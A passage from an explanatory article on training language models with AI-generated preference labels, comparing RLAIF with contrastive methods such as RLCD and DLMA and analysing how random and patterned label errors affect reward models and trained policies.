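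| Quality judged | RLCD over untrained model, 7B data | Implied: RLAIF over untrained model, 7B data | RLCD over untrained model, 30B data | Implied: RLAIF over untrained model, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, on harmlessness prompts | 82.8% | 46% | 78.9% | 71% |
| Helpfulness, on harmlessness prompts | 77.0% | 58% | 78.3% | 74% |
| Helpfulness, on helpfulness prompts | 90.7% | 63% | 81.3% | 83% |
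| Outline quality | 76.0% | 46% | 55.7% | 69% |

The two 46 percent figures are within sampling error of a tie, but the 58 and 63 percent figures are not. On this estimate, RLAIF with 7B data made the policy somewhat more helpful but did not improve harmlessness or outlines. RLAIF with 30B data improved all four measures.

RLAIF looked better on another measure, in which Yang and colleagues scored the finished policies with a separate reward model they had trained on human preferences. On harmlessness prompts, the untrained model averaged 0.26, RLAIF with 7B data 1.11 and RLCD 1.43. On helpfulness prompts, the averages were −1.01, 0.06 and 0.98. RLAIF achieved more than half of RLCD's improvement over the untrained model on both tasks. It also beat a third method, fine-tuning the model on the answers from RLCD's positive prompts.

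Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. On helpfulness prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 79 tokens, with a standard deviation of 106, so some of them probably rambled to the 300-token limit. RLAIF with 7B data cut the average to about 35 tokens, while RLCD raised it to 118. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF policy replied that he was an American inventor and businessman, while the RLCD policy wrote a long paragraph about the phonograph, the movie camera and the light bulb. A policy that stops rambling can score better than the untrained model and still lose badly to one that gives full answers. With 30B data, RLAIF's answers on these prompts averaged 85 tokens, much closer to RLCD's 108, and the judges were evenly split.

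The paper therefore supports the claim that RLAIF with a 7B labeler performed much worse than a good alternative, but it doesn't establish that RLAIF had no effect.

### Labels that were worse than chance

Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's data to find out what the models had learned. They also checked the training labels with their separate reward model.

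| Measurement | RLAIF, harmlessness | RLCD, harmlessness | RLAIF, helpfulness | RLCD, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels, 7B data | 44% | 54% | 56% | 68% |
| Reward model accuracy, 7B data | 35.6% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Correct training labels, 30B data | 46% | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Reward model accuracy, 30B data | 45.7% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The reward model's accuracy of 35.6 percent is well below the roughly 50 percent that random labels would produce. Reversing its choice on every pair would have raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent. The model had therefore learned a real pattern from the labels, but one that favored the wrong response in most pairs.

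Position bias alone can't produce that result. Both answers come from the same prompt, so the better one is equally likely to be first or second, and a labeler that always picked the second would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues do suspect a bias toward the second position, which fits the five randomly chosen harmlessness pairs they print, where LLaMA-7B preferred the second answer every time.

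They offer two explanations for the reversal. The scoring instructions often contain words such as "harmful" or "toxic", and these words may make a small base model more likely to favor a harmful continuation, even when the instruction asks for the less harmful one. Several of the instructions also ask for helpfulness, and in a conversation about committing a crime, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one.

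Adding Anthropic's worked examples to the labeling prompt helped, but the 7B labeler still performed poorly. Reward model accuracy on harmlessness rose from 35.6 to 40.6 percent with the 7B labeler, and from 45.7 to 57.0 percent with the 30B one. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that larger labelers are more accurate. GPT-4 still judged the RLCD policy more harmless in 80.2 percent of comparisons with the policy trained on the 7B labeler's preferences, even when the labeling prompt included worked examples.

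However, these accuracies poorly predict how the trained policy behaves. Without worked examples, the 30B labeler produced a harmlessness reward model that scored below chance, yet Yang and colleagues found that the resulting policy avoided harm reasonably well. Worked examples raised the 30B reward model above chance, but the policy then collapsed into a stock reply. When someone mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologized, said it wasn't sure how to help and offered to ask some questions. RLCD's own 7B reward model was right on only 52.4 percent of the harmlessness pairs, yet its policy easily beat the untrained model.

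Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels may contain errors. The test pairs also consist of answers from Anthropic's models, whereas in training the reward model has to rank answers from LLaMA-7B, so it could rank the test pairs badly and still do an acceptable job in training. The 35.6 percent is good evidence that the 7B labels were unreliable, but it doesn't directly measure how much damage they did.

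Yang and colleagues also used each method's own reward model to choose its training settings. For each method, they tried up to 24 combinations of training length and KL penalty and kept the one whose answers scored best on that reward model. A faulty reward model would therefore also have led them to choose poor settings.

### Same answers, different labels

In the experiments described so far, the 7B labeler was weak and also had to compare very similar answers. An additional experiment separates these two problems. Yang and colleagues took the pairs generated with RLCD's opposed prompts and had LLaMA label them using the RLAIF scoring prompts, so only the labels differed from RLCD's.

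With 7B data, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original RLCD labels in 86.0 percent of comparisons on harmlessness, 75.8 percent on helpfulness in the same conversations, 86.3 percent on helpfulness prompts and 88.8 percent on outlines. With 30B data, the figures were 54.6, 53.2, 47.3 and 36.4 percent, respectively. LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse answer on request but could not reliably identify the better one afterward, while LLaMA-30B could do both.

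This result weakens the explanation that the answers were too similar. If similarity had been the main problem, the 7B labeler should have done much better on the contrasting pairs. But the relabeled version lost to RLCD by at least as much as ordinary RLAIF did, so the contrast between answers hardly helped when LLaMA-7B did the labeling.

Smaller tests rule out other explanations. LLaMA-7B's soft labels were mostly close to 0.5, so Yang and colleagues tried rounding them to hard labels like RLCD's. RLCD still won 85.3 percent of the harmlessness comparisons and 87.5 percent on helpfulness prompts. They also improved RLAIF's answers by generating both answers in each pair with RLCD's positive prompt, but RLCD won by about the same margins as before.

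In the third test, human-labeled pairs replaced 20 percent of each method's own pairs. RLCD's win rate against RLAIF fell from 85.4 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness prompts and from 84.8 to 68.9 percent on harmlessness prompts. A fairly small share of reliable labels thus removed most of RLAIF's disadvantage on helpfulness.

### How close is too close?

An appendix to the paper gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. Suppose that answers to a prompt vary in quality along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The labeler perceives each answer's quality with a random error, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and picks the answer that seems better. For two answers from the same prompt, it is right with probability

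$$P(\text{correct})=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

Yang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1, since the same model writes and labels the answers, and calculate that 75 percent of labels are correct. In a simulation, this falls to 52.8 percent for pairs whose true qualities differ by no more than 0.2. They then consider opposed prompts whose average qualities are 3 apart. Even when two answers differ by no more than 0.2, the one from the positive prompt is better 57.4 percent of the time, because that prompt produces better answers on average.

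The measured labels were much less accurate than this. On helpfulness, 56 percent of the 7B labels were correct, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 5. The 30B labeler was correct 66 percent of the time, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 1.8. Both values of $\sigma$ are probably too high, because the reward model that checked the labels also makes mistakes. For RLCD with 7B data, 68 percent of the labels were correct, which implies that the averages of its two prompts were only about 0.7 apart, compared with 3 in the example.

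With these values, the model's results match the relabeling experiment. Only about 11 percent of pairs from a single prompt differ by 0.2 or less, so near-ties are too rare to be the main problem for a good labeler. For a labeler whose errors are five times as large as the normal variation in quality, almost every pair is effectively a near-tie. Moving the averages 0.7 apart barely helps this labeler, but it does help a method that gets its labels from the prompts.

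However, random errors can't explain the harmlessness labels, because they would leave the labeler's accuracy at 50 percent or above, and LLaMA-7B's was 44 percent. Accuracy below 50 percent requires a consistent error, such as the suspected reaction to the word "harmful".

### A second test, on Llama 2

LLaMA-7B was an unpromising labeler because it had never been trained to follow instructions. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this weakness in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. They used Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, and first fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. RLAIF was again a baseline for a rival method, this time direct large model alignment (DLMA).

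A separate public model scored the harmfulness of the policies' answers. Lower is better, and the scores include the starting models.

| Policy | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, 7B | Anthropic harmlessness prompts, 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, 13B | Anthropic harmlessness prompts, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before preference training | 6.28 | 9.75 | 6.05 | 10.04 |
| RLAIF | 6.12 | 9.39 | 5.13 | 8.32 |
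| RLCD | 3.32 | 5.04 | −0.14 | 3.89 |
| DLMA | 1.92 | 4.69 | −1.11 | 3.25 |

At 7B, RLAIF hardly changed the scores, while RLCD nearly halved them. At 13B, RLAIF had a visible but modest effect. GPT-4's judgments at 7B fit this pattern. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection for safety training, DLMA won 55 percent and lost 8 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and won 56 percent and lost 8 percent against RLAIF. These results are more direct evidence than Yang and colleagues provide that RLAIF with a 7B labeler can leave a model's harmlessness almost unchanged.

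The labels were again poor. Llama 2 7B agreed with human annotators 56.8 percent of the time when asked which answer was better in 1,000 pairs written by the model itself from opposed prompts. The 13B model agreed 60.6 percent of the time and the 70B model 66.2 percent. Alpaca instruction tuning did not make the 7B model a good labeler, although it is light compared with the tuning that later models of this size receive.

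DLMA gets more out of the same model by never asking for a verdict. Like RLCD, it writes one answer $y_1$ with a positive prompt $p_+$ and another answer $y_2$ with a negative prompt $p_-$. It then uses the model $\pi$ to calculate how probable each answer is under each prompt:

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid p_-,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_2\mid p_-,x)}$$

Suppose the first answer is 20 times as probable under the positive prompt as under the negative one, while the second is half as probable. Then $R$ is log 20 minus log 0.5, or about 3.7, and the first answer counts as better. Training uses DPO, except that the loss subtracts a multiple of $R$ from the policy's preference for the first answer, so the policy has to separate the answers further when $R$ is large.

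With this method, Llama 2 7B agreed with the human annotators on 79.4 percent of the pairs, compared with 56.8 percent when asked directly. It also did better than the 70B model asked directly. The 7B model evidently had information about which answer was safer that the usual labeling prompt did not extract.

Part of this success comes from how the pairs were made, though. Each pair has one answer from each prompt, so a score that compares the prompts will mostly recover which prompt produced which answer, and RLCD already uses that as its label. On answers from other sources, the method agreed with human labels on only 51.0 percent of pairs. But the score does seem to capture something more, because when Liu and colleagues generated both answers with the same prompt, GPT-4's preference for the first answer still increased with $R$.

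They also tested the parts of the method separately on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The full version won 30 percent and lost 17 percent of comparisons with a version that omitted $R$ and relied on the prompts for its labels. Against a version that kept $R$ but wrote both answers with the same prompt, it won 53 percent and lost 24 percent. Here the contrast between the answers mattered more than the scoring. In Yang and colleagues' relabeling experiment, the contrast had made almost no difference, probably because it only helps when the labels favor the better answer.

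These baselines call for some caution. Liu and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another model, for Llama 2 7B, RLAIF, RLCD and the method that imitates good answers. Eleven of the twelve figures are identical to those in the RLCD paper, although the models and test prompts are different. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The problem doesn't directly affect the harm scores or win rates, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

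### Pairs that are built to differ

Later work has also controlled how far apart the two answers are. One option is to score the answers first and select pairs by the difference. *AIR* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B and found that pairs 2 or 3 points apart trained the best models. Pairs 1 point apart added noise, and those at least 4 points apart were so easy that the model overfitted. But scores may be too coarse to separate similar answers. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, chose direct comparisons because models that scored answers one at a time often gave similar answers the same score.

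Another option is to use two models of different sizes and label the larger model's answer as better without checking. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this on an 8B model from Tülu 3, a project that publishes its training data. Tülu 3's own recipe uses answers from models as large as 72B and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues replaced both with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, paired with answers from the 1.5B version. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's own 8B model across 11 benchmarks.

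The preferred answers in that experiment came from a model no stronger than the policy, so the policy could not have improved by imitating them. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B version, and its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the score fell to 63.2, so the gain depended on the direction of the labels. These 2025 results show that a small model can supply useful preference data without being able to judge answers, as RLCD's results with opposed prompts had suggested in 2023.

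Researchers still disagree about how much the gap itself contributes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answer matters most, and that a larger contrast helps mainly because it usually comes with a better preferred answer. Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred answer is about as good as the policy's own, the size of the gap matters more. When Yang and colleagues used the positive prompt for both RLAIF answers, the better answers brought no gain without a contrast. This favors Geng and colleagues' view, but LLaMA-7B's poor labels may have hidden any benefit from the better answers.

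On reasoning tasks, whether the labels are correct may matter less than expected. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs of mathematical solutions from a 4B model. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its accuracy from about 71.1 to 73.0 percent, but reversing the preference also produced a small gain. They attribute this to differences in reasoning quality that the final answer does not capture. A small improvement after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

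## What wrong labels do to the trained model

In Lee and colleagues' labeling test, PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7 percent of summary pairs and PaLM 2 L on 78.0 percent. These figures don't show how much the wrong labels will harm a model trained on them. That depends largely on whether the errors are random, in which case more data averages them out, or follow a pattern, which more data reinforces.

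### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a labeler gives the right label with probability $p$ on every pair, whatever the answers contain. Count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average label is then

$$p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong label as −1, a perfect labeler averages 1 and a coin flip averages 0. A labeler with 78 percent accuracy averages 0.56, and one with 62.7 percent accuracy averages 0.254. On average, a pair from the weaker labeler therefore pushes training in the right direction less than half as hard as a pair from the stronger one.

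More pairs can compensate for wrong labels. If each label is right with probability $p$, the lead of right labels over wrong ones across $n$ pairs grows in proportion to $n(2p-1)$, while the random scatter grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the same ratio of lead to scatter as $p$ falls toward $1/2$, $n$ has to grow as $1/(2p-1)^2$.

| Label accuracy | Average signal, $2p-1$ | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels | Pairs needed, relative to 78% | Largest score gap |
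|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.0% | 0.56 | 3.2 times | 1 | 1.27 |
| 62.7% | 0.254 | 15.5 times | 4.9 times | 0.52 |
| 52.5% | 0.05 | 400 times | 125 times | 0.10 |
| 35.6% | −0.288 | no number is enough | no number is enough | −0.59 |

The last row uses the accuracy of the harmlessness reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on LLaMA-7B's labels. A labeler with that accuracy would have a negative average signal, so training on more of its pairs would push the model further toward the wrong order.

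Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for noise. They assume random flips at a known rate, a simplified policy, and a starting model whose answers are varied enough to learn from. Their factor comes from an upper limit on the error, so it gives only a rough count. The derivation above is also approximate, because accurate labels vary less than inaccurate ones. For pairs with a clear right answer, the factor between the two PaLM 2 models is closer to 6.6 than to 4.9.

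If the errors really are random, labels from a small model can still be worth buying. Labels from PaLM 2 XS would have to cost less than about a fifth as much as labels from PaLM 2 L, and the developer would also have to generate and train on five times as many pairs.

### Smaller score gaps, same ranking

Random errors also limit the reward model's scores. Take a pair in which one answer is plainly better. The labeler still picks the other one with probability $1-p$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces that rate, which means a score gap of

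$$\Delta_{\max}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap levels off at 0.52 with PaLM 2 XS's accuracy, no matter how good the better answer is, but it can reach 1.27 with PaLM 2 L's accuracy.

On most pairs, even an ideal labeler would not always choose the same answer. If it would prefer answer A with probability $q$, and each noisy label matches its choice with probability $p$, the noisy labels favor A with probability $\tfrac12+(2p-1)(q-\tfrac12)$. This rises with $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so given enough data, a reward model trained on poor labels still ranks the answers correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

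A small gap between two answers' scores is a problem because the reward model's own estimation errors can more easily reverse their order. The size of the gap is not a serious problem in itself, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, and a developer can lower $\beta$. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Lee and colleagues used, a gap of 0.52 would still multiply the odds of the better answer by about 33,000.

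Chowdhury and colleagues' correction restores the full gap. If $\varepsilon=1-p$ is the share of flipped labels, it replaces the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A loss correction for random label flips can account for a labeler that is right 62.7 percent of the time. It multiplies the loss for the given label by 2.47 and subtracts 1.47 times the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. But the developer has to know or guess the flip rate, and still needs more pairs than with clean labels.

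### Human labels are noisy too

These calculations treat every disagreement with a human as an independent mistake by the labeler, but some are the human's mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench are wrong.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the participant had chosen it. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

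A reward model can improve on its human training labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human preferences, then flipped every label that contradicted the model's prediction. This changed 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and 20 percent in the Reddit summaries. DPO produced better models with the flipped labels than with the originals.

If human and AI errors are independent, the AI labeler's true accuracy $p$ follows from human accuracy $h$ and measured agreement $a$ through $2a-1=(2p-1)(2h-1)$. If the human labels in Lee and colleagues' test were 90 percent correct, PaLM 2 XS's true accuracy would be 65.9 percent and PaLM 2 L's 85.0 percent. Both figures are higher than the measured agreement, but the factor of 4.9 between the labelers doesn't change, because $2h-1$ cancels. The formula fails if people and the labeler share a bias, such as a preference for long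 answers, because agreement then overstates how good the labels are.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Gao and colleagues treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, then corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of them to test the effect of noise. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on the resulting labels with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those of the SFT model, according to the same reward model.

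Below 30 percent noise, 10 additional points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise, but at 50 percent it made the model worse. On this scale, PaLM 2 L's disagreement rate of 22 percent is in the range where added noise had a smaller effect, while PaLM 2 XS's rate of 37 percent is close to the range where it had a larger one.

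The shape of the curve roughly fits the square law, under which a pair labeled correctly with probability $p$ carries as much information as $(2p-1)^2$ clean pairs. That is 0.16 clean pairs at 30 percent noise, 0.04 at 40 percent and 0.01 at 45 percent. A large dataset can make up for most of this loss until the noise leaves almost no signal.

Newer 7B models can be more sensitive to wrong labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need the frozen starting model. Training raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, from 17.1 to 32.1 percent. With 20 percent of the labels flipped at random, the win rate rose to only 25.1 percent, so the flips removed nearly half the gain. UltraFeedback presumably contains errors already, which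 would put the true noise rate above 20 percent.

Easy tasks tolerate more label noise. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40 percent of the labels flipped. By the square law, these pairs were worth about 400 clean ones. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews 0.88 on average after ordinary DPO, compared with 0.99 after training on clean labels. The corrected loss brought the average back to 0.99. The noise did more damage with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, where the average fell from 0.99 to 0.78 and the correction raised it only to 0.94.

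Other tests of noise correction are less encouraging. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset at random and found that correction slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip depended on the pair, corrected versions of DPO also lost accuracy, though less than ordinary DPO. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had an interest in showing the limits of existing ones.

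### Why reward model accuracy can hide the damage

Wu's experiments with small reward models confirm that noise can shrink the score gaps while preserving the ranking. He swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's human data and trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average score gap halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. The formula $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of labels left unswapped, predicts that the gap will halve at 25 percent.

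Accuracy changed far less. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent swapped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B was similarly resilient. It scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels corrupted at random, close to its result without noise, and 53.2 percent with entirely random labels. Safety scores fell least, while scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more.

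Wu tested how corrupted reward models affect a policy's output by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. Choosing from more answers helped steadily less as corruption increased, and at 50 percent corruption the picks were no better than random ones. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

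The correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Random errors can therefore leave a reward model with a systematic preference, because features other than quality influence its scores more when the labels carry no information.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it matters if labeling errors fall on close calls. Gao and colleagues compared uniform random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect pairs of similar quality, and found no significant difference at the same error rate. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' noise at worst made the label on a near-tie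 random, whereas Wu reversed all the closest pairs, which created a consistent pattern for the reward model to learn.

Discarding uncertain pairs helps against some kinds of noise. When errors were concentrated in pairs whose responses were close in quality, Gao and colleagues got better policies by keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 80 percent, even though this removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random. The confidence came from the same 11B reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer with only a weak labeler has no such model. Increasing the KL penalty, which doesn't require one, generally didn't help.

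### Errors that follow a pattern

If the longer answer is better in 62.7 percent of a dataset's pairs, a labeler that always prefers the longer answer would make as many errors as PaLM 2 XS. But the reward model could predict all of that labeler's labels from length alone. With more data, the reward model would learn to reward length more precisely, and the policy would learn to write longer answers. The same can happen with a confident tone or a neat list if the labeler mistakes it for quality.

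Position bias is often less harmful than a bias toward features of the text. The reward model never sees the order in which the labeler read the answers, so if that order is random, position bias acts much like randomly flipped labels. Position bias may explain much of PaLM 2 XS's deficit, since more than half of its verdicts depended on the order. Randomizing the order doesn't help against a labeler's bias toward its own writing, because the labeler favors that writing in either position.

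Training can greatly amplify a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters whose condition affects their choices, gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50 to 53 percent. In the reward model, this becomes a score gap of $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favored answer by $e^{0.12/0.05}$, or about 11. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would then give the favored one in 92 percent of the cases where it gives either. Real training often stops short of this optimum. It also amplifies genuine differences in quality, so a small bias matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

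A related effect may explain why Yang and colleagues' harmlessness reward model was less accurate (35.6 percent) than the LLaMA-7B labels it was trained on (44 percent). Training would have averaged out the random errors and left the consistent ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two percentages come from different pairs.

Methods designed for noisy labels can fail when the noise has a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favored shorter answers, and trained Pythia-2.8B on them. Once 20 percent of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO built to resist noise, ranked answers less accurately than ordinary DPO. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method that gives less weight to suspicious pairs reduced the relative error of ordinary DPO by 0.25 when flips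 were random, but by only 0.14 when they depended on features of the answers. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which again requires reliable labels.

### A strong labeler with a patterned error

Large labelers make systematic errors too. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) showed this using Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build an empire over many turns. The labelers read descriptions of two positions and predicted which would lead to the higher final score. The researchers could check these predictions against the results of completed games. For many of the positions, the game's built-in computer players finished the game eight times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

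Freeciv also displays a running score, which a labeler could use as a shortcut. In some pairs, the position with the higher current score leads to the lower final score, for example because the other player has invested in growth that raises the score later. Liu and colleagues call these pairs scoreboard traps. They occur in ordinary play, and nobody designed them to mislead the labeler.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 3,592 pairs for training. Its labels matched the actual outcomes on 67.8 percent of all pairs but only 48.9 percent of the traps. Liu and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen2.5-7B on these pairs, one with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels and the other with the actual outcomes. They tested both judges on pairs from games not in the training data.

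| Judge | Accuracy on traps | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on outcomes | 61.0% | 85.9% |

If the labels had been 67.8 percent accurate with independent errors, the judge would have learned more slowly on both ordinary pairs and traps, but it would not have learned to pick the wrong position in most traps. It probably did so because it learned to rely on the running score, which mostly agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. When Liu and colleagues let a judge trained on outcomes read only the score numbers, it was right on 84.2 percent of ordinary pairs and 11.3 percent of traps.

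The researchers trained each of the two judges only once, and the uncertainty ranges for their trap accuracy just touch, at about 48 percent. The gap was similar when they compared each judge at its best point in training, but the ranges did not overlap. The judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels scored 44.4 percent, and the one trained on outcomes scored 69.2 percent.

A larger labeler would not have helped much. Five recent OpenAI models scored between 25.8 and 34.3 percent on the traps, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about eight points higher than the untrained 7B model. When the prompt warned that the visible score can mislead, the range rose to 31.7 to 37.8 percent, still well below chance. The outcome labels worked because they came from playing the games to the end, a check that doesn't exist for most summaries or advice.

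## What a small model gains when a large model does the labeling

A bad labeler can spoil training for a policy of any size, so the failures with LLaMA-7B's labels are weak evidence about small policies. A better test is to train a 7B policy on labels from a much stronger model. Sharma and colleagues did this in February 2024, using GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as labelers. They also tested whether the large model helps more by labeling or by writing demonstrations.

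### Labels from GPT-4, or answers from GPT-4

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues kept the single-turn conversations, which left about 46,000 prompts with answers by GPT-3.5. They used base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, and trained each one in two ways.

In one training setup, the model imitated an answer to every prompt. In the other, the RLAIF pipeline, it imitated answers to only 10 percent of the prompts. DPO then trained it on the other 41,000 or so, using labeled pairs of one answer by the demonstrator and one by the policy. The split was set at 10 percent because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first demonstrations and hardly at all with the rest.

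The results come from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The labeler was also the judge and used the same prompt in both roles. This should favor RLAIF, which trains the policy directly on the judge's preferences.

When the demonstrations came from GPT-3.5, AI feedback raised the win rate of most base models by more than 10 points over SFT alone, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat RLAIF with GPT-4's labels for every base model. The same was true when Claude provided both the answers and the labels.

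The researchers then had GPT-4 write the demonstrations for the RLAIF pipeline as well. The policies started out much stronger, and adding feedback did little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers. When Claude provided both the demonstrations and the labels for Llama 7B, the RLAIF policy ended up worse than the one that only imitated Claude. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback helps mainly when the demonstrator is weaker than the labeler. Many public datasets have this mismatch because their creators collected demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and later collected labels from GPT-4.

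One reason for the result is that a choice between two answers provides only one bit of information, while a written answer provides hundreds of tokens for the small model to imitate. In the version with GPT-3.5 demonstrations, the policy also was never trained on an answer by GPT-4, only on GPT-4's choices between a GPT-3.5 answer and the policy's own.

The evaluation may exaggerate the advantage of imitation. GPT-4 has a known bias toward models trained on its own output, and a policy that imitates GPT-4's answers picks up its style directly. Repeating the experiment with Claude has the same problem, because Claude both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. All the scores came from model judges, so it is uncertain whether people would also have preferred the imitating models.

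Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People who write demonstrations in bulk may put little effort into them, so human labels can add quality that the demonstrations lack.

An appendix repeats the test on Mistral 7B with a separate reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model predicted GPT-4's choice on 84 percent of held-out pairs, and the policy's reward rose in almost every run. But the policy's AlpacaEval win rate changed by only −0.9 to +3.4 points, compared with gains of 14.4 points from DPO and about 20 from SFT on GPT-4's answers. The researchers' limited computing budget allowed them to train only a small add-on to the model, and they suspect this limited PPO's gains.

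### Two 7B models, far apart

Llama 7B may have gained little because its own answers were too poor to make informative pairs, or because it couldn't learn much from feedback. To find out, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on the pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made with Llama 7B's. Both models had started with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers.

| Policy | Trained on pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
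|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the win rate by 2.6 points for both policies, little more than the standard error of about 1.7 points on each score. Changing the policy moved it by 23.5 points with either set of pairs. Llama 7B's answers were evidently good enough to train Mistral 7B, while training on Mistral's answers helped Llama little.

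The two policies have about the same number of parameters and were trained with the same labeler and prompts, so the gap between them must come from how their developers built and trained the base models. When Mistral 7B came out in 2023, it matched a Llama model with 34 billion parameters on many benchmarks.

However, the table shows final scores rather than gains, and Mistral 7B was already ahead before any feedback. If the 14.4-point gain in the appendix is from the same run, Mistral started at about 57 percent. Llama 7B started at 45 percent or lower, unless feedback made it worse. At least 12 of the 26 points between the two models on their own pairs would then already have existed after SFT.

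The swap may also have changed only one answer in each pair, since the paper's usual design takes the other from GPT-3.5. Replacing one 7B model's answers with another's made little difference in this experiment, but pairs with much better answers might still have helped Llama.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model may only be able to improve as far as the base model's internal representations already capture the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They didn't test this directly.

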